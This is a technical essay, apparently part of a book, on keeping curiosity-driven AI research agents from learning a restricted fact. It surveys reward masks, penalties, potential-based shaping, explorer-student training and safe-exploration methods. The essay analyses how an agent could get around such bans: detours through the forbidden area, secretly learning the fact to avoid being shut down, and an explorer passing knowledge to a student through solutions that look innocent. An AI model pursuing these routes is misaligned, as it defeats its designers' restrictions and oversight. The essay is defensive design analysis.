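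In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the useful part of curiosity the value of information, meaning an estimate of how much it would help to know something. They consider the objection that nobody can calculate the benefit of looking at an odd patch of soil that might hide treasure. They answer that an AI can learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and then check similar ones whenever that takes little effort. They think a superintelligence would most likely work this way, and that even one that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with this calculation.

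If they are right, an agent without a curiosity reward would still investigate some restricted topics that had no obvious use. For example, the solvent agent might have learned that unexplained results in neighbouring compounds often lead to better solvents. It would then have a reason to investigate an unexplained result in class K, even if it had no idea what it would find.

An agent trained without a curiosity reward may still develop a taste for exploring. A commenter on Soares's post argues that training produces curiosity wherever curiosity helps to earn reward. For this to happen, the environment must contain surprises the agent can learn to predict, the agent must be able to remember and use what it finds out, and it must have enough time to benefit from what it learns. Training an agent to do research would usually meet all these conditions.

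### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good gave this kind of interest a precise basis in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal decision-maker. Let a stand for the available actions, o for the possible results of an observation, and U for utility. The theorem is

average over o of [max over a of E(U | a, o)] ≥ max over a of E(U | a)

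The left side is the decision-maker's expected value if it observes before choosing, and the right side is its expected value if it chooses now. Observing first can't be worse on average, because the decision-maker could ignore the result and make its original choice. It is strictly better whenever some possible result would make a different action better than that choice.

Suppose the solvent agent must choose between two projects. A conventional one is certain to bring 4 units of task reward. A risky one brings 10 units if X, the feature that makes class K so poisonous, is either of two particular candidates, and nothing otherwise. The agent considers eight candidates equally likely, including those two, so the risky project is worth 2.5 units on average and the agent picks the conventional one. If it could learn X first without giving up any reward, it would choose the risky project a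 quarter of the time and earn 10 units, and choose the conventional one the rest of the time and earn 4. Its average would rise from 4 units to 5.5, so learning X is worth 1.5 units even to an agent with no curiosity.

The year in which chemists first made class K is also a restricted fact, but a useless one. At β = 0.5, an information-gain reward adds 1.5 units for learning either the year or X. With this reward, the agent would give up 1.5 units to learn the year and 3 to learn X. Without it, the agent would give up nothing for the year but still 1.5 for X. Removing the reward therefore works best on the facts that matter least, since designers usually restrict a fact because of what somebody could do with it.

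The theorem has conditions, and a ban may break some of them. Getting the information must not reduce the agent's reward, so a test that took away 2 units wouldn't be worth running for a gain of 1.5. The agent must also update its beliefs correctly, which a language model may not do. Finally, learning must not change the agent's prospects in some other way. If the designers would end the project on discovering that the agent knew X, the agent could lose more than it gained by learning X. That might lead it to avoid X, but it might also give it a reason to learn X secretly.

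### An AI that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose removing agency as well as curiosity. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals to pursue in the world. One of its two parts would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it to advance their work or to estimate whether another AI's planned action would cause harm.

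A system like this wouldn't give up anything to enter class K, because it doesn't choose experiments or earn anything from them. This deals with instrumental interest, which dropping the curiosity reward does not. But it isn't enough to satisfy a fact ban, because the system's purpose is to find the best explanation for its data, and explaining data on classes J and L may involve working out X. It could also tell a user which forbidden experiment would reveal the most. Somebody could even turn it back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. The restriction would then have to apply to the questions people may ask and the data the system receives.

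### Curiosity as a training aid

Another commenter on Soares's post raises the main objection to doing without curiosity altogether. A superintelligence may be able to plan its investigations by calculating their value, but a system that isn't yet intelligent first has to develop that ability. Curiosity rewards help it practise and improve its picture of the world before it can tell what will be useful. The maze and Atari experiments support this, since agents given only a rare task reward often never found it.

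The compromise is to reward curiosity during training and then remove the reward. This has a clear advantage when class K is off limits, because designers can do the exploratory training in a simulator that contains nothing about it. The agent would learn how to investigate without being rewarded for exploring class K, and it would no longer be rewarded for novelty when designers later put it in the real laboratory.

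Setting β to zero in a finished agent removes the curiosity reward but doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because a reward affects behaviour only through training. An agent that has learned to spend one day in five on whatever is least familiar will continue to do so. The designers have to keep training it with β = 0, and even then training will remove only habits that lower the task reward. If an occasional look at a forbidden compound doesn't lower the solvent agent's task reward, the habit could survive. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that language models might acquire useful strategies as ends in themselves, as people did with curiosity.

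Making curiosity a permanent goal is the worst of these options for a research agent working near a restricted field, because the agent's incentive to enter the field grows for as long as the ban holds. If the agent already explores well enough, perhaps because it is built on a capable language model, its designers have little reason to add a curiosity reward. Otherwise, they should probably use the reward only in training, keep the restricted field out of that training, and finish with a period in which the agent is rewarded only for the task.

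### Does an optimal agent have to try everything?

One theoretical result appears to make all these choices irrelevant. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are sure to perform optimally in the end, whatever world they are in. Their main theorem is this:

If the true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, the probability that it happens or becomes inaccessible is 1.

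The terms have exact meanings:

- **Value** is the agent's expected discounted reward from now on, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has a value of 1.
- **Strongly asymptotically optimal** means that, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between the agent's value and the best value possible from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1.
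- **The No Heaven Assumption** is that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, so the agent can't secure nearly maximal reward forever.
- **Inaccessible** is the opposite of accessible infinitely often. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, forever, from which a fixed computable course of action would bring the event about within a set number of steps with at least some fixed probability ε above zero.

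The proof depends on Cohen and colleagues' Try Everything Lemma. If an agent gives up a course of action after a finite number of tries, there is a computable world that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would fail to be optimal in that world. So a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. If each try brings about E with a probability of at least 1%, the chance that E still hasn't happened is at most 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

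Cohen and colleagues were mainly concerned with the agent's destruction, but E can be any event whose occurrence can be determined from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, including the agent learning the restricted result. Under the theorem's assumptions, the solvent agent will eventually learn X unless it permanently loses any real opportunity to do so. A penalty that leaves the experiment possible can only delay this. Permanently removing the samples and equipment could prevent it if no other route to X remains.

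The theorem need not apply to a real research agent. It assumes an agent that can't rule out any computable world, including absurd ones in which the next forbidden experiment brings perfect reward forever, and a designer can build an agent that ignores such possibilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser, even though AIXI considers every computable world. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring when the likely benefit no longer justifies the likely loss.

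Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the second action never giving a reward and 25% to it giving one from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action immediately is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the safe action. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to about 99%. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. If the second action were a forbidden experiment, this agent would not repeat it forever. That is only partly reassuring, because running the experiment once may be enough to learn the result.

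The theorem also sets no time limit. An agent that tried the forbidden experiment at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on would try it infinitely often, but only seven times in its first million steps. If each try had a 1% chance of success, the agent would have a 6.8% chance of learning the result by then. A laboratory therefore can't use a guarantee about infinite time to work out the risk of running an agent for five years.

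The result depends on the agent being optimal, not on its having a curiosity reward. Of the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review, two explore to gain information, but the third, which uses Thompson sampling, has no curiosity reward. It picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and then picks again. It meets a weaker standard, optimality on average over time, for which the paper proves a similar theorem. Either the event happens or opportunities for it stop making up a lasting share of the agent's time. A group of agents that each commit to a different hypothesis and pool their results could explore in much the same way. If one of them committed to the hypothesis that class K contains the best solvent, it would investigate class K without any reward for novelty.

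The theorem may not apply to an agent with a curiosity reward, because such a reward doesn't ensure that the agent will eventually be optimal in every computable world. The result is therefore a reason not to demand that guarantee from a research agent. Cohen and colleagues replace it with a weaker guarantee for an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

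## Masking, penalising or cancelling the reward

Designers who use a curiosity reward, even if only in training, can try to alter it so that it gives the agent no reason to enter the no-go area. The simplest alteration is a mask, which sets the curiosity reward to zero inside the area and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

### The detour around a mask

A mask removes the direct incentive to explore what it covers. With class K masked, the solvent agent earns nothing for its first look at a class K compound, instead of a novelty bonus of 1. But it may still look, because what it learns there can increase the bonus it earns outside the class.

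Suppose permitted study earns 1 unit of curiosity reward per step. The agent could instead spend two unpaid steps on class K and pick up a technique that triples what it learns from permitted compounds, so that every later step earns 3 units. Over T steps, the two plans bring:

- Permitted study throughout: T
- Detour through class K: 3 × (T − 2) = 3T − 6
- Gain from the detour: 2T − 6

The detour breaks even at 3 steps. It gains 14 units over 10 steps and 194 over 100. If the work never ends but the agent discounts future rewards, the gains are almost the same, at 14.3 units for γ = 0.9 and 194.03 for γ = 0.99. Only a short-sighted agent, with γ below about 0.58, would stay out.

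When a detour earns nothing, the mask makes the agent avoid it, because permitted study still earns a bonus. The agent would sacrifice up to 2 units of task reward to avoid a two-step crossing, even when the crossing leads to a permitted result.

A mask also needs a program that recognises the restricted area, and the program will make mistakes. In the earlier visit-count example, the bonus was 1 in the restricted field and 0.01 in a mature permitted one. If the program missed 5% of class K compounds, an agent choosing among them at random would still earn 0.05 per step on average, five times as much as in the mature field. Training would then reinforce whatever led the agent to the missed compounds.

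### A fixed penalty

The next repair is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent enters the area. The penalty has to exceed the gain from the detour, and that gain depends on how much time the agent has left. The table shows the agent's net gain from entering.

| Penalty for entering | 10 steps left | 13 steps left | 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mask only) | +14 | +20 | +194 |
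| 20 | −6 | 0 | +174 |
| 194 | −180 | −174 | 0 |

A penalty of 20 keeps the agent out when it has 10 steps left, but an agent with 100 steps left would accept the penalty and go in. Designers who tested the penalty only in short trials would conclude that it worked.

Raising the penalty to 194 removes the incentive at 100 steps, but an agent with 10 steps left would then give up as much as 180 units to stay out of class K. It would abandon its remaining permitted work, worth 10 units, if that work carried a 6% risk of touching class K by accident. This avoidance would make the agent useless for testing waste or studying compounds near the boundary.

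A penalty of exactly 2T − 6, recalculated at every step, would make the agent indifferent. But the designers would need to know how much the restricted technique speeds up permitted learning, which nobody can measure without studying class K. If the technique quadrupled the rate instead of tripling it, the gain over 100 steps would be 292 units, and a penalty of 194 would be far too small.

### Turning novelty into a penalty

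Designers who can't list everything dangerous could reverse the sign of the novelty bonus, so that anything unfamiliar lowers the score. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a study from April 2026, did this to select better answers from a language model. It started from a common method in which a model writes N answers to a question and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. As N grows, the method becomes more likely to pick an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model, and accuracy eventually falls.

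The researchers trained a small network to imitate the inner layers of the reward model on ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. The network's error on a new answer then indicated how unusual the answer was, much as in RND, and they subtracted it from the score:

score = reward − λ × error

With λ = 0.8, an ordinary answer with a reward of 1.4 and an error of 0.2 scores 1.24, while a strange answer with a reward of 2.0 and an error of 1.5 scores 0.8.

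The answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of correct selections when the method chose among 512 answers to each question.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus error | Lowest error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

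Although the error network had trained only on GSM8K, it remained useful on questions it had not seen. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. Imitating a random network, as standard RND does, helped much less. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, that approach reached 74.9% at best, against 81.0% for imitating the reward model. A larger error network imitated the reward model more accurately but did slightly worse, apparently because it also imitated the reward model well on unusual answers.

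This is good evidence that prediction error can identify answers on which a reward model is unreliable. But a research agent needs to make unfamiliar proposals. The penalty would lower the score of a proposal to study class K and that of an equally unfamiliar proposal for a harmless new solvent by the same amount. It would also barely penalise a restricted topic that the training examples covered.

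The study used a fixed error network and only selected among finished answers. If designers used the penalty to train an agent and let the network keep learning, each visit to class K would reduce the penalty for the next one. Reversing the sign only inside class K would leave permitted novelty unpenalised, but this penalty would have the same problem over longer periods.

### Paying the bonus and taking it back

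Potential-based shaping doesn't require designers to estimate the gain from a detour. They assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ = 0.9, and the potential is 0 in the permitted laboratory, 2 in the corridor and 10 in the class K laboratory. A round trip then brings:

| Move | F | Value at the start of the trip |
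|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to corridor | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Corridor to class K | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 6.3 |
| Class K to laboratory | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −8.1 |
| Total | | 0 |

Staying in the class K laboratory doesn't help, because each further step there brings 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The payments cancel on any route because their discounted sum telescopes, meaning that each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

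[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change its starting potential, Φ(s₀). The other term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, and designers can set it to zero if the task does end. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a reward of this form doesn't change a task's optimal policies. It also preserves the difference in value between any two actions, so it meets the definition of reward-level indifference for an agent that plans perfectly.

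Novelty bonuses don't normally have this form. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that two recent ones, E3B and NovelD, lack it and may therefore change the optimal policy. Novelty also depends on the agent's whole history, whereas the original theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current situation.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simple way around this. They give the agent its bonus as usual until the last step of an episode, then subtract everything it has received, adjusted for discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an episode has four steps, with a bonus of 1 on the second and 0.5 on the third. The deduction on the fourth is 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses add up to 0.9 + 0.405 = 1.305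 and the deduction is 0.729 × 1.79 = 1.305, so the total is zero.

The bonus and the deduction define a potential, so the designers don't have to choose one. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later. Prediction error and RND meet this condition, but empowerment generally does not.

### The experiments with keys and cliffs

Forbes and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. They added a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a square in the same episode. The bonus could make it worthwhile to delay reaching the goal. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step reduces the value of the goal by 0.005, while a second visit to the same square earns 0.0125.

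In a longer follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) deducted each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end of the episode. They proved that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies can be written as a bonus with matching deductions. The table gives their results for the strongest bonus they tested. In the last three rows, they also subtracted the average bonus from each bonus.

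| Reward | Training steps until the agent reached the goal reliably | Average steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | never | about 635, near the limit of 640 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end of the episode | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The agent thus needed the bonus to learn the task, but leaving it in place made the agent waste time. When the average was not subtracted, the version with a deduction at the end never learned the task, probably because steady bonuses followed by one large deduction taught the agent that places it reached late in an episode were bad.

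The advantage shrank when the bonus was weaker. At the weakest setting, the agent learned the task in 1.46 million steps with an ordinary bonus and 1.67 million with deduction at the end. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to ignore the bonus before it had solved the task.

The first paper also used RND in a small world where the agent had to walk along a cliff without falling. With an ordinary RND bonus, the agent kept exploring and didn't reach the goal. When the program deducted the bonus at the end and subtracted the average, the agent did as well as one with no bonus. These worlds are small and have obvious goals, but the results show that deductions can remove a distraction without removing all the help a bonus gives.

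### What cancelling the bonus doesn't remove

The theorem covers which policies are best once learning is complete, but not where the agent goes while it learns. Forbes and colleagues intend the agent to seek the bonus "in the short term", since otherwise the bonus would not help. One visit during training may be enough for the agent to learn a restricted fact, and cancelling the reward afterwards does not remove that knowledge.

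Cancelling the curiosity reward also leaves the task reward as it was. The effect on the detour therefore depends on what the extra 2 units per step consist of:

- If they are curiosity reward and the program cancels every bonus, permitted ones included, the gain from the detour disappears.
- If the program cancels only the bonus for class K, the gain is still 2T − 6, as it was with a mask.
- If the technique leads to better solvents and the extra units are task reward, the detour still pays even when the program cancels every bonus. The agent then gains 2 units on each of the T − 2 steps after the detour, or 2T − 4 in total.

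If a perfect planner is indifferent to a bonus, the bonus can only help a learner that isn't yet perfect. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) treat bonuses as corrections to an agent's mistaken estimates of value. Common learning algorithms don't account for the value of information, so a novelty bonus stands in for it. An agent that already estimated that value correctly would explore as much as it should without a bonus.

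The cancelled bonus therefore influences the agent only until it anticipates the deduction. Until then, the bonus can draw the agent into class K as well as into useful permitted work. An agent that can plan its experiments weeks ahead might anticipate the deduction from the start, and then the bonus would neither tempt it nor help it explore.

This suggests using a mask and cancellation together. The mask would keep the bonus from rewarding visits to class K while the agent is learning, and the deductions would remove the curiosity-based reason for a detour once it has learned to plan. I know of no experiment that has tried the combination on a no-go area.

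Lidayan and colleagues also define potentials over what an agent has observed so far instead of over its current situation, which suits information gain. Suppose the potential is the number of bits the agent has learned about X, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Learning all 3 bits in one step earns 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 units. After that, the agent loses 0.03 units at every step, because its potential stays at 3 and 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. Over an endless future, the discounted losses cancel the gain. If the project stopped after another 100 steps, the discounted losses would total only 1.88 units, and the agent would keep 1.09 unless the program deducted the rest at the end.

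Lidayan and colleagues prove that rewards of this form preserve the best learning strategies when training optimises how an agent learns. When training optimises an ordinary policy, their proof requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. A potential based on knowledge of a fixed fact like X can fall, because misleading evidence can temporarily make an agent less certain of that fact.

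### Why deductions fail in long episodes

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, where the original RND agent had done well. With deduction at the end of the episode, the agent never earned any game reward.

The adjustment for discounting caused the problem. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. Penalties this large quickly made the agent's choices rigid. Shorter delays worked better, but even with the best delay, one step, the agent scored significantly lower than ordinary RND. A research project lasting months would face the same problem unless its designers used a discount factor very close to 1 or deducted the bonuses at short intervals.

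The deductions must also match what the agent received. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation among the features of modern training systems that can affect these guarantees. Burda and colleagues' RND code, for example, divides the bonus by a number that can shrink during training. If that number fell from 0.1 to 0.01 between the bonus and the deduction, an agent that earned a raw bonus of 1 would gain 10 and lose 100, before any adjustment for discounting. The program should therefore record the bonus after normalisation and deduct that amount.

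### Letting the task reward control the bonus

Some methods limit the bonus's effect on the task without cancelling it. The simplest one Forbes and colleagues tested in 2025 reduces the bonus steadily to zero. In their Montezuma's Revenge runs, the bonus reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Designers who plan to finish training on the task reward alone risk a similar drop, at least when the task reward is very rare.

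Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, keeps the curiosity bonus but corrects it when it would make the agent prefer an action that is worse for the task. The agent estimates future task reward and future curiosity reward separately, and the program reduces the bonus just enough that the agent no longer prefers that action.

Suppose work on class J brings 5 units of task reward and 1 of curiosity reward, while work on class K brings 4 units of task reward and 3 of curiosity reward. Without a correction, the agent prefers K because its total is 7 and J's is 6. ADOPS would reduce the curiosity bonus for K by slightly more than 1, and the agent would choose J.

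The best version, which introduced the corrections gradually, scored significantly higher than ordinary RND in Montezuma's Revenge. But ADOPS preserves only the order of the options, not the size of the gap between them. On task reward alone, the agent would need more than 1 extra unit to choose K over J, but after the correction it would need almost nothing. Potential-based shaping would leave the difference at 1, so ADOPS protects less well here. ADOPS also needs accurate estimates of each action's value, and the agent's estimates are likely to be poor for a field it has never visited.

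*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduces EIPO, a method that adjusts the weight of curiosity automatically. EIPO maximises the sum of the task and curiosity rewards, on condition that the agent earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on the task alone. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so the program trains two policies at the same time, one on both rewards and one on the task reward alone. It gives the task more weight when the policy trained on both rewards falls behind on the task, and gives curiosity more weight when that policy does better.

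Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND on 61 Atari games. EIPO had an estimated 0.65 probability of beating training on the task reward alone, compared with 0.49 for ordinary RND, so ordinary RND gave no consistent benefit. EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a fixed schedule for fading out the bonus. In most games EIPO shifted weight toward the task reward as training went on, but in some, such as Carnival, it needed a larger curiosity bonus near the end. Its gains were less consistent when it used Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error bonus instead of RND.

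In MIT News' *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity*, Zhang-Wei Hong, one of the paper's lead authors, said that a problem that used to take a week to solve now took a few hours. That is a practical advantage, but EIPO's condition concerns only the agent's task score. If options J and K each bring 4 units of task reward and K brings more curiosity reward, EIPO lets curiosity break the tie in favour of K. If K brings 5 units of task reward and J brings 4, the condition itself pushes the agent toward K. To protect a no-go area, designers would have to add a second condition that refers to the area directly.

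### A separate explorer

The repairs so far leave one model to do both the exploring and the final work. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* divides these jobs between two language models that start as copies of the same base model:

1. An explorer trains on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and an RND bonus for unfamiliar ones. It earns the bonus only when its answer is correct.
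2. A filter discards solutions that are wrong, too long or stuck in repetition. It then keeps the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 in each round.
3. The other copy, called the student, learns to imitate these solutions.
4. The student then trains on correctness alone, with no novelty bonus.

The student can become the starting point for another round, and several explorers can work in parallel. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Every version except the base model had the same budget of 300 reinforcement learning updates.

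| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 43.42 |
| Correctness reward only | 45.63 |
| Correctness reward plus novelty bonus | 45.08 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.93 |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.81 |

Giving the novelty bonus directly to the model made it slightly worse at mathematics than training on correctness alone. It also left the model below its starting level on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. The student avoided that damage and outscored a model trained on correctness alone for four times as many steps, which reached 47.28%.

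This design is attractive for a no-go area because the student never receives a curiosity reward, so it has no curiosity-based incentive to enter class K, although it may still have an incentive to seek restricted knowledge that helps with the task. But the student can still learn what the explorer found. If the explorer entered class K, worked out X and used it to solve a problem, the filter would pass the solution, because it checks correctness, length and repetition but not subject. Keeping the shortest solution might even favour the one that uses X, since knowing X could save many steps of reasoning.

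The paper's measurements suggest that such methods would spread. On one set of competition problems, explorers in a single round produced an average of 12.6 different final answers per problem. Their students produced 9.9, compared with 8.5 for a model trained on correctness alone. Over several rounds, the students' reasoning strategies also became nearly as varied as the explorers'. The researchers wanted the students to pick up this variety, and the procedure would not distinguish a forbidden strategy from any other.

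The handover from explorer to student is a good place to intervene, because the explorer passes on written solutions and none of its internal parameters. With at most 500 solutions per round, a chemist who spent ten minutes on each could read them all in about two working weeks. Discarding a solution that uses X also has an advantage over penalising the student for it, because the student never receives the solution and so learns neither to use X nor to avoid the area.

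A topic check could still miss indirect influence. An explorer that knows X might propose only those class J compounds that lack the dangerous feature, without mentioning class K. The student could learn the pattern by imitation, and any explorer trained from it in the next round would start with that knowledge. The explorer and student also start from the same base model, so habits might pass between them more easily through solutions that look innocent. The experiments covered only mathematics and didn't test for this.

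Reading the solutions also cannot prevent harm the explorer does while it searches. Wrong answers to mathematics problems are harmless, but an explorer in a laboratory could make a class K compound before anyone checked its report. Designers would have to run the explorer in a simulator without class K, or physically prevent it from reaching the restricted materials. They would also have to store or destroy the explorer and its records as carefully as the restricted data, because the explorer or its records may contain X even if the student does not.

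## Limiting exploration with safety constraints or a human mentor

Designers can also leave the curiosity reward unchanged and restrict what the agent may do to earn it. They can limit visits to the no-go area, or let the agent explore only when a person chooses its actions.

### Curiosity within a budget

The usual way to write such a limit is as a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises one quantity while keeping another within a budget d:

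maximise E[total information gain] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

A safety constraint can limit the number of steps an agent takes in restricted states. This limit stays the same however large the curiosity reward is, whereas a large enough reward would outweigh a penalty on those steps and make entry worthwhile.

However, the budget applies to an average. With d = 0.1, the agent may make an average of one visit per ten episodes. If a single visit can reveal X, the forbidden fact about class K, the agent could have a better than even chance of learning X within seven episodes. Even with d = 0.001, the chance of at least one visit over 1,000 episodes could reach 63%.

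### How ActSafe explores

Many constrained methods respect the limit only once training is over. ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues introduced in *ACTSAFE* (2024), is meant to respect it from the first episode. It works like this:

1. The designers supply at least one policy that they know stays within the budget, perhaps from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations.
2. The agent learns a probabilistic model of its world. For each action, the model gives a best guess of the result and a margin of error. Any version of the world that fits within the margins counts as plausible.
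3. The agent is pessimistic about the constraint. It works out what each policy would cost in the worst plausible world and rules out any policy that could exceed d.
4. It is optimistic about what it can learn. From the remaining policies, it picks the one that could take it through the states its model is least sure about. This uncertainty serves as the curiosity reward.
5. It runs that policy for an episode and updates the model. As the margins shrink, more policies pass the test in step 3.
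6. After a set number of episodes, it switches to maximising the task reward under the same limit.

Suppose the solvent agent has a budget of 0.1 and three possible plans.

| Plan | Expected visits to class K, across plausible worlds | Curiosity reward | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat familiar syntheses | 0 to 0.01 | 1 | allowed |
| Study class J | 0.01 to 0.08 | 3 | chosen |
| Study compounds on the border of class K | 0.02 to 0.40 | 9 | ruled out |

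If the work on class J narrows the last range to between 0.02 and 0.07, the agent will study the border next.

As and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every episode's expected cost stays within d, where the designers choose δ. After enough episodes, the agent also comes within a chosen margin of the best policy it can safely reach. This may take very long, because the number of episodes the proof requires grows at least with the sixth power of their length, so doubling their length requires at least 64 times as many.

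The proof assumes that the agent knows the cost of every state in advance and is unsure only about where its actions lead. It also assumes that costs change gradually, whereas the cost of a yes-or-no ban jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Designers could spread the jump over a buffer of permitted compounds, but the agent could then no longer use some of them. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. Any experiment would then have some tiny chance of straying into class K, so no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero.

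In two simple simulations, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without exceeding the safety limit. The limit was exceeded both by a version that planned with its best estimate of the environment instead of the worst plausible case and by OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

For simulated robots that learn from camera images, the researchers replaced the exact statistics with a group of neural networks. They let the robots collect data for 200,000 steps before the limit applied, because the networks needed training before they could keep exploration safe. ActSafe then broke the limit much less than competing methods. On tasks with rare rewards, it did far better than an agent without curiosity and exceeded the limit only once.

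A few collisions during a warm-up may be acceptable for a robot. But 200,000 unrestricted steps would give the solvent agent plenty of time to learn X, so its designers would have to run the warm-up in a simulator that contains nothing about class K.

### What the 2026 methods add

ActSafe ignores the task while it explores, so it may perform poorly for a long time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which pursues the task and curiosity together and has a cautious policy to fall back on. Before each action, the agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then handed over to the fallback. If the limit is 0.1 and the harm so far is 0.03, the agent goes ahead when the estimate is 0.05 and hands over at once when it is 0.09.

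They prove that SOOPER stays within its budget throughout learning, and that the total reward it loses while learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes. On a real remote-controlled car that had to pass three tyres, it earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward without exceeding the budget. SOOPER can try out risky behaviour in its learned model of the world instead of in reality. This suits a car, but a topic ban forbids simulating class K as well as synthesising it.

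*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by checking against a limited number of sampled plausible worlds instead of searching for the worst one. The method still guarantees safety with high probability, and it explores without a curiosity bonus.

Many earlier guarantees depend on Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, instead use a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update however much data there is. In a simulation of a rover on Martian terrain, their method explored in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, while the older method took 10.73 seconds and had one. They also report that their method certified nearly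 three times as many places as safe, but their count of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 squares on the map, so the timings are better evidence. However, their method needs more steps to explore.

### A safe set that grows and a ban that should not

These methods were built for physical dangers that nobody has fully identified. The agent starts in a small area because it knows little, and it is supposed to expand that area as it learns. But a ban declared by the designers should not change as the agent learns.

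Murali and colleagues' rover illustrates the enlargement. It measures the slope where it stands and uses a limit on how quickly slopes can change between squares to work out which other squares are safe. Similarly, suppose the designers told the solvent agent to avoid any compound with a potency above 10, and that a single structural change can shift potency by at most 2. If a class J compound has a potency of 4, everything within three changes of it is safe. Some harmless members of class K could meet that test, and the agent would then enter the class, breaking the ban even though it was right that those compounds were safe.

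Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that the permitted zone can keep growing only if data from inside it reduce uncertainty about what lies outside. A ban on learning certain facts is meant to prevent data inside the zone from revealing what lies outside.

The process stops when neither the zone nor the model can improve any further. Yang and colleagues show that finding the best possible model each round is as hard as a classic problem with no known fast solution, so they use a faster approximation. In one simulation, the zone grew to cover everything that was truly safe, and in another it covered about half. Coverage depends heavily on how abruptly the designers assume the world can change. When the researchers raised that setting from 1.73, the true value, to 2.0, the first simulation's coverage fell from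 100% to about 1%. Setting it too low is worse, because the agent may then treat unsafe places as safe.

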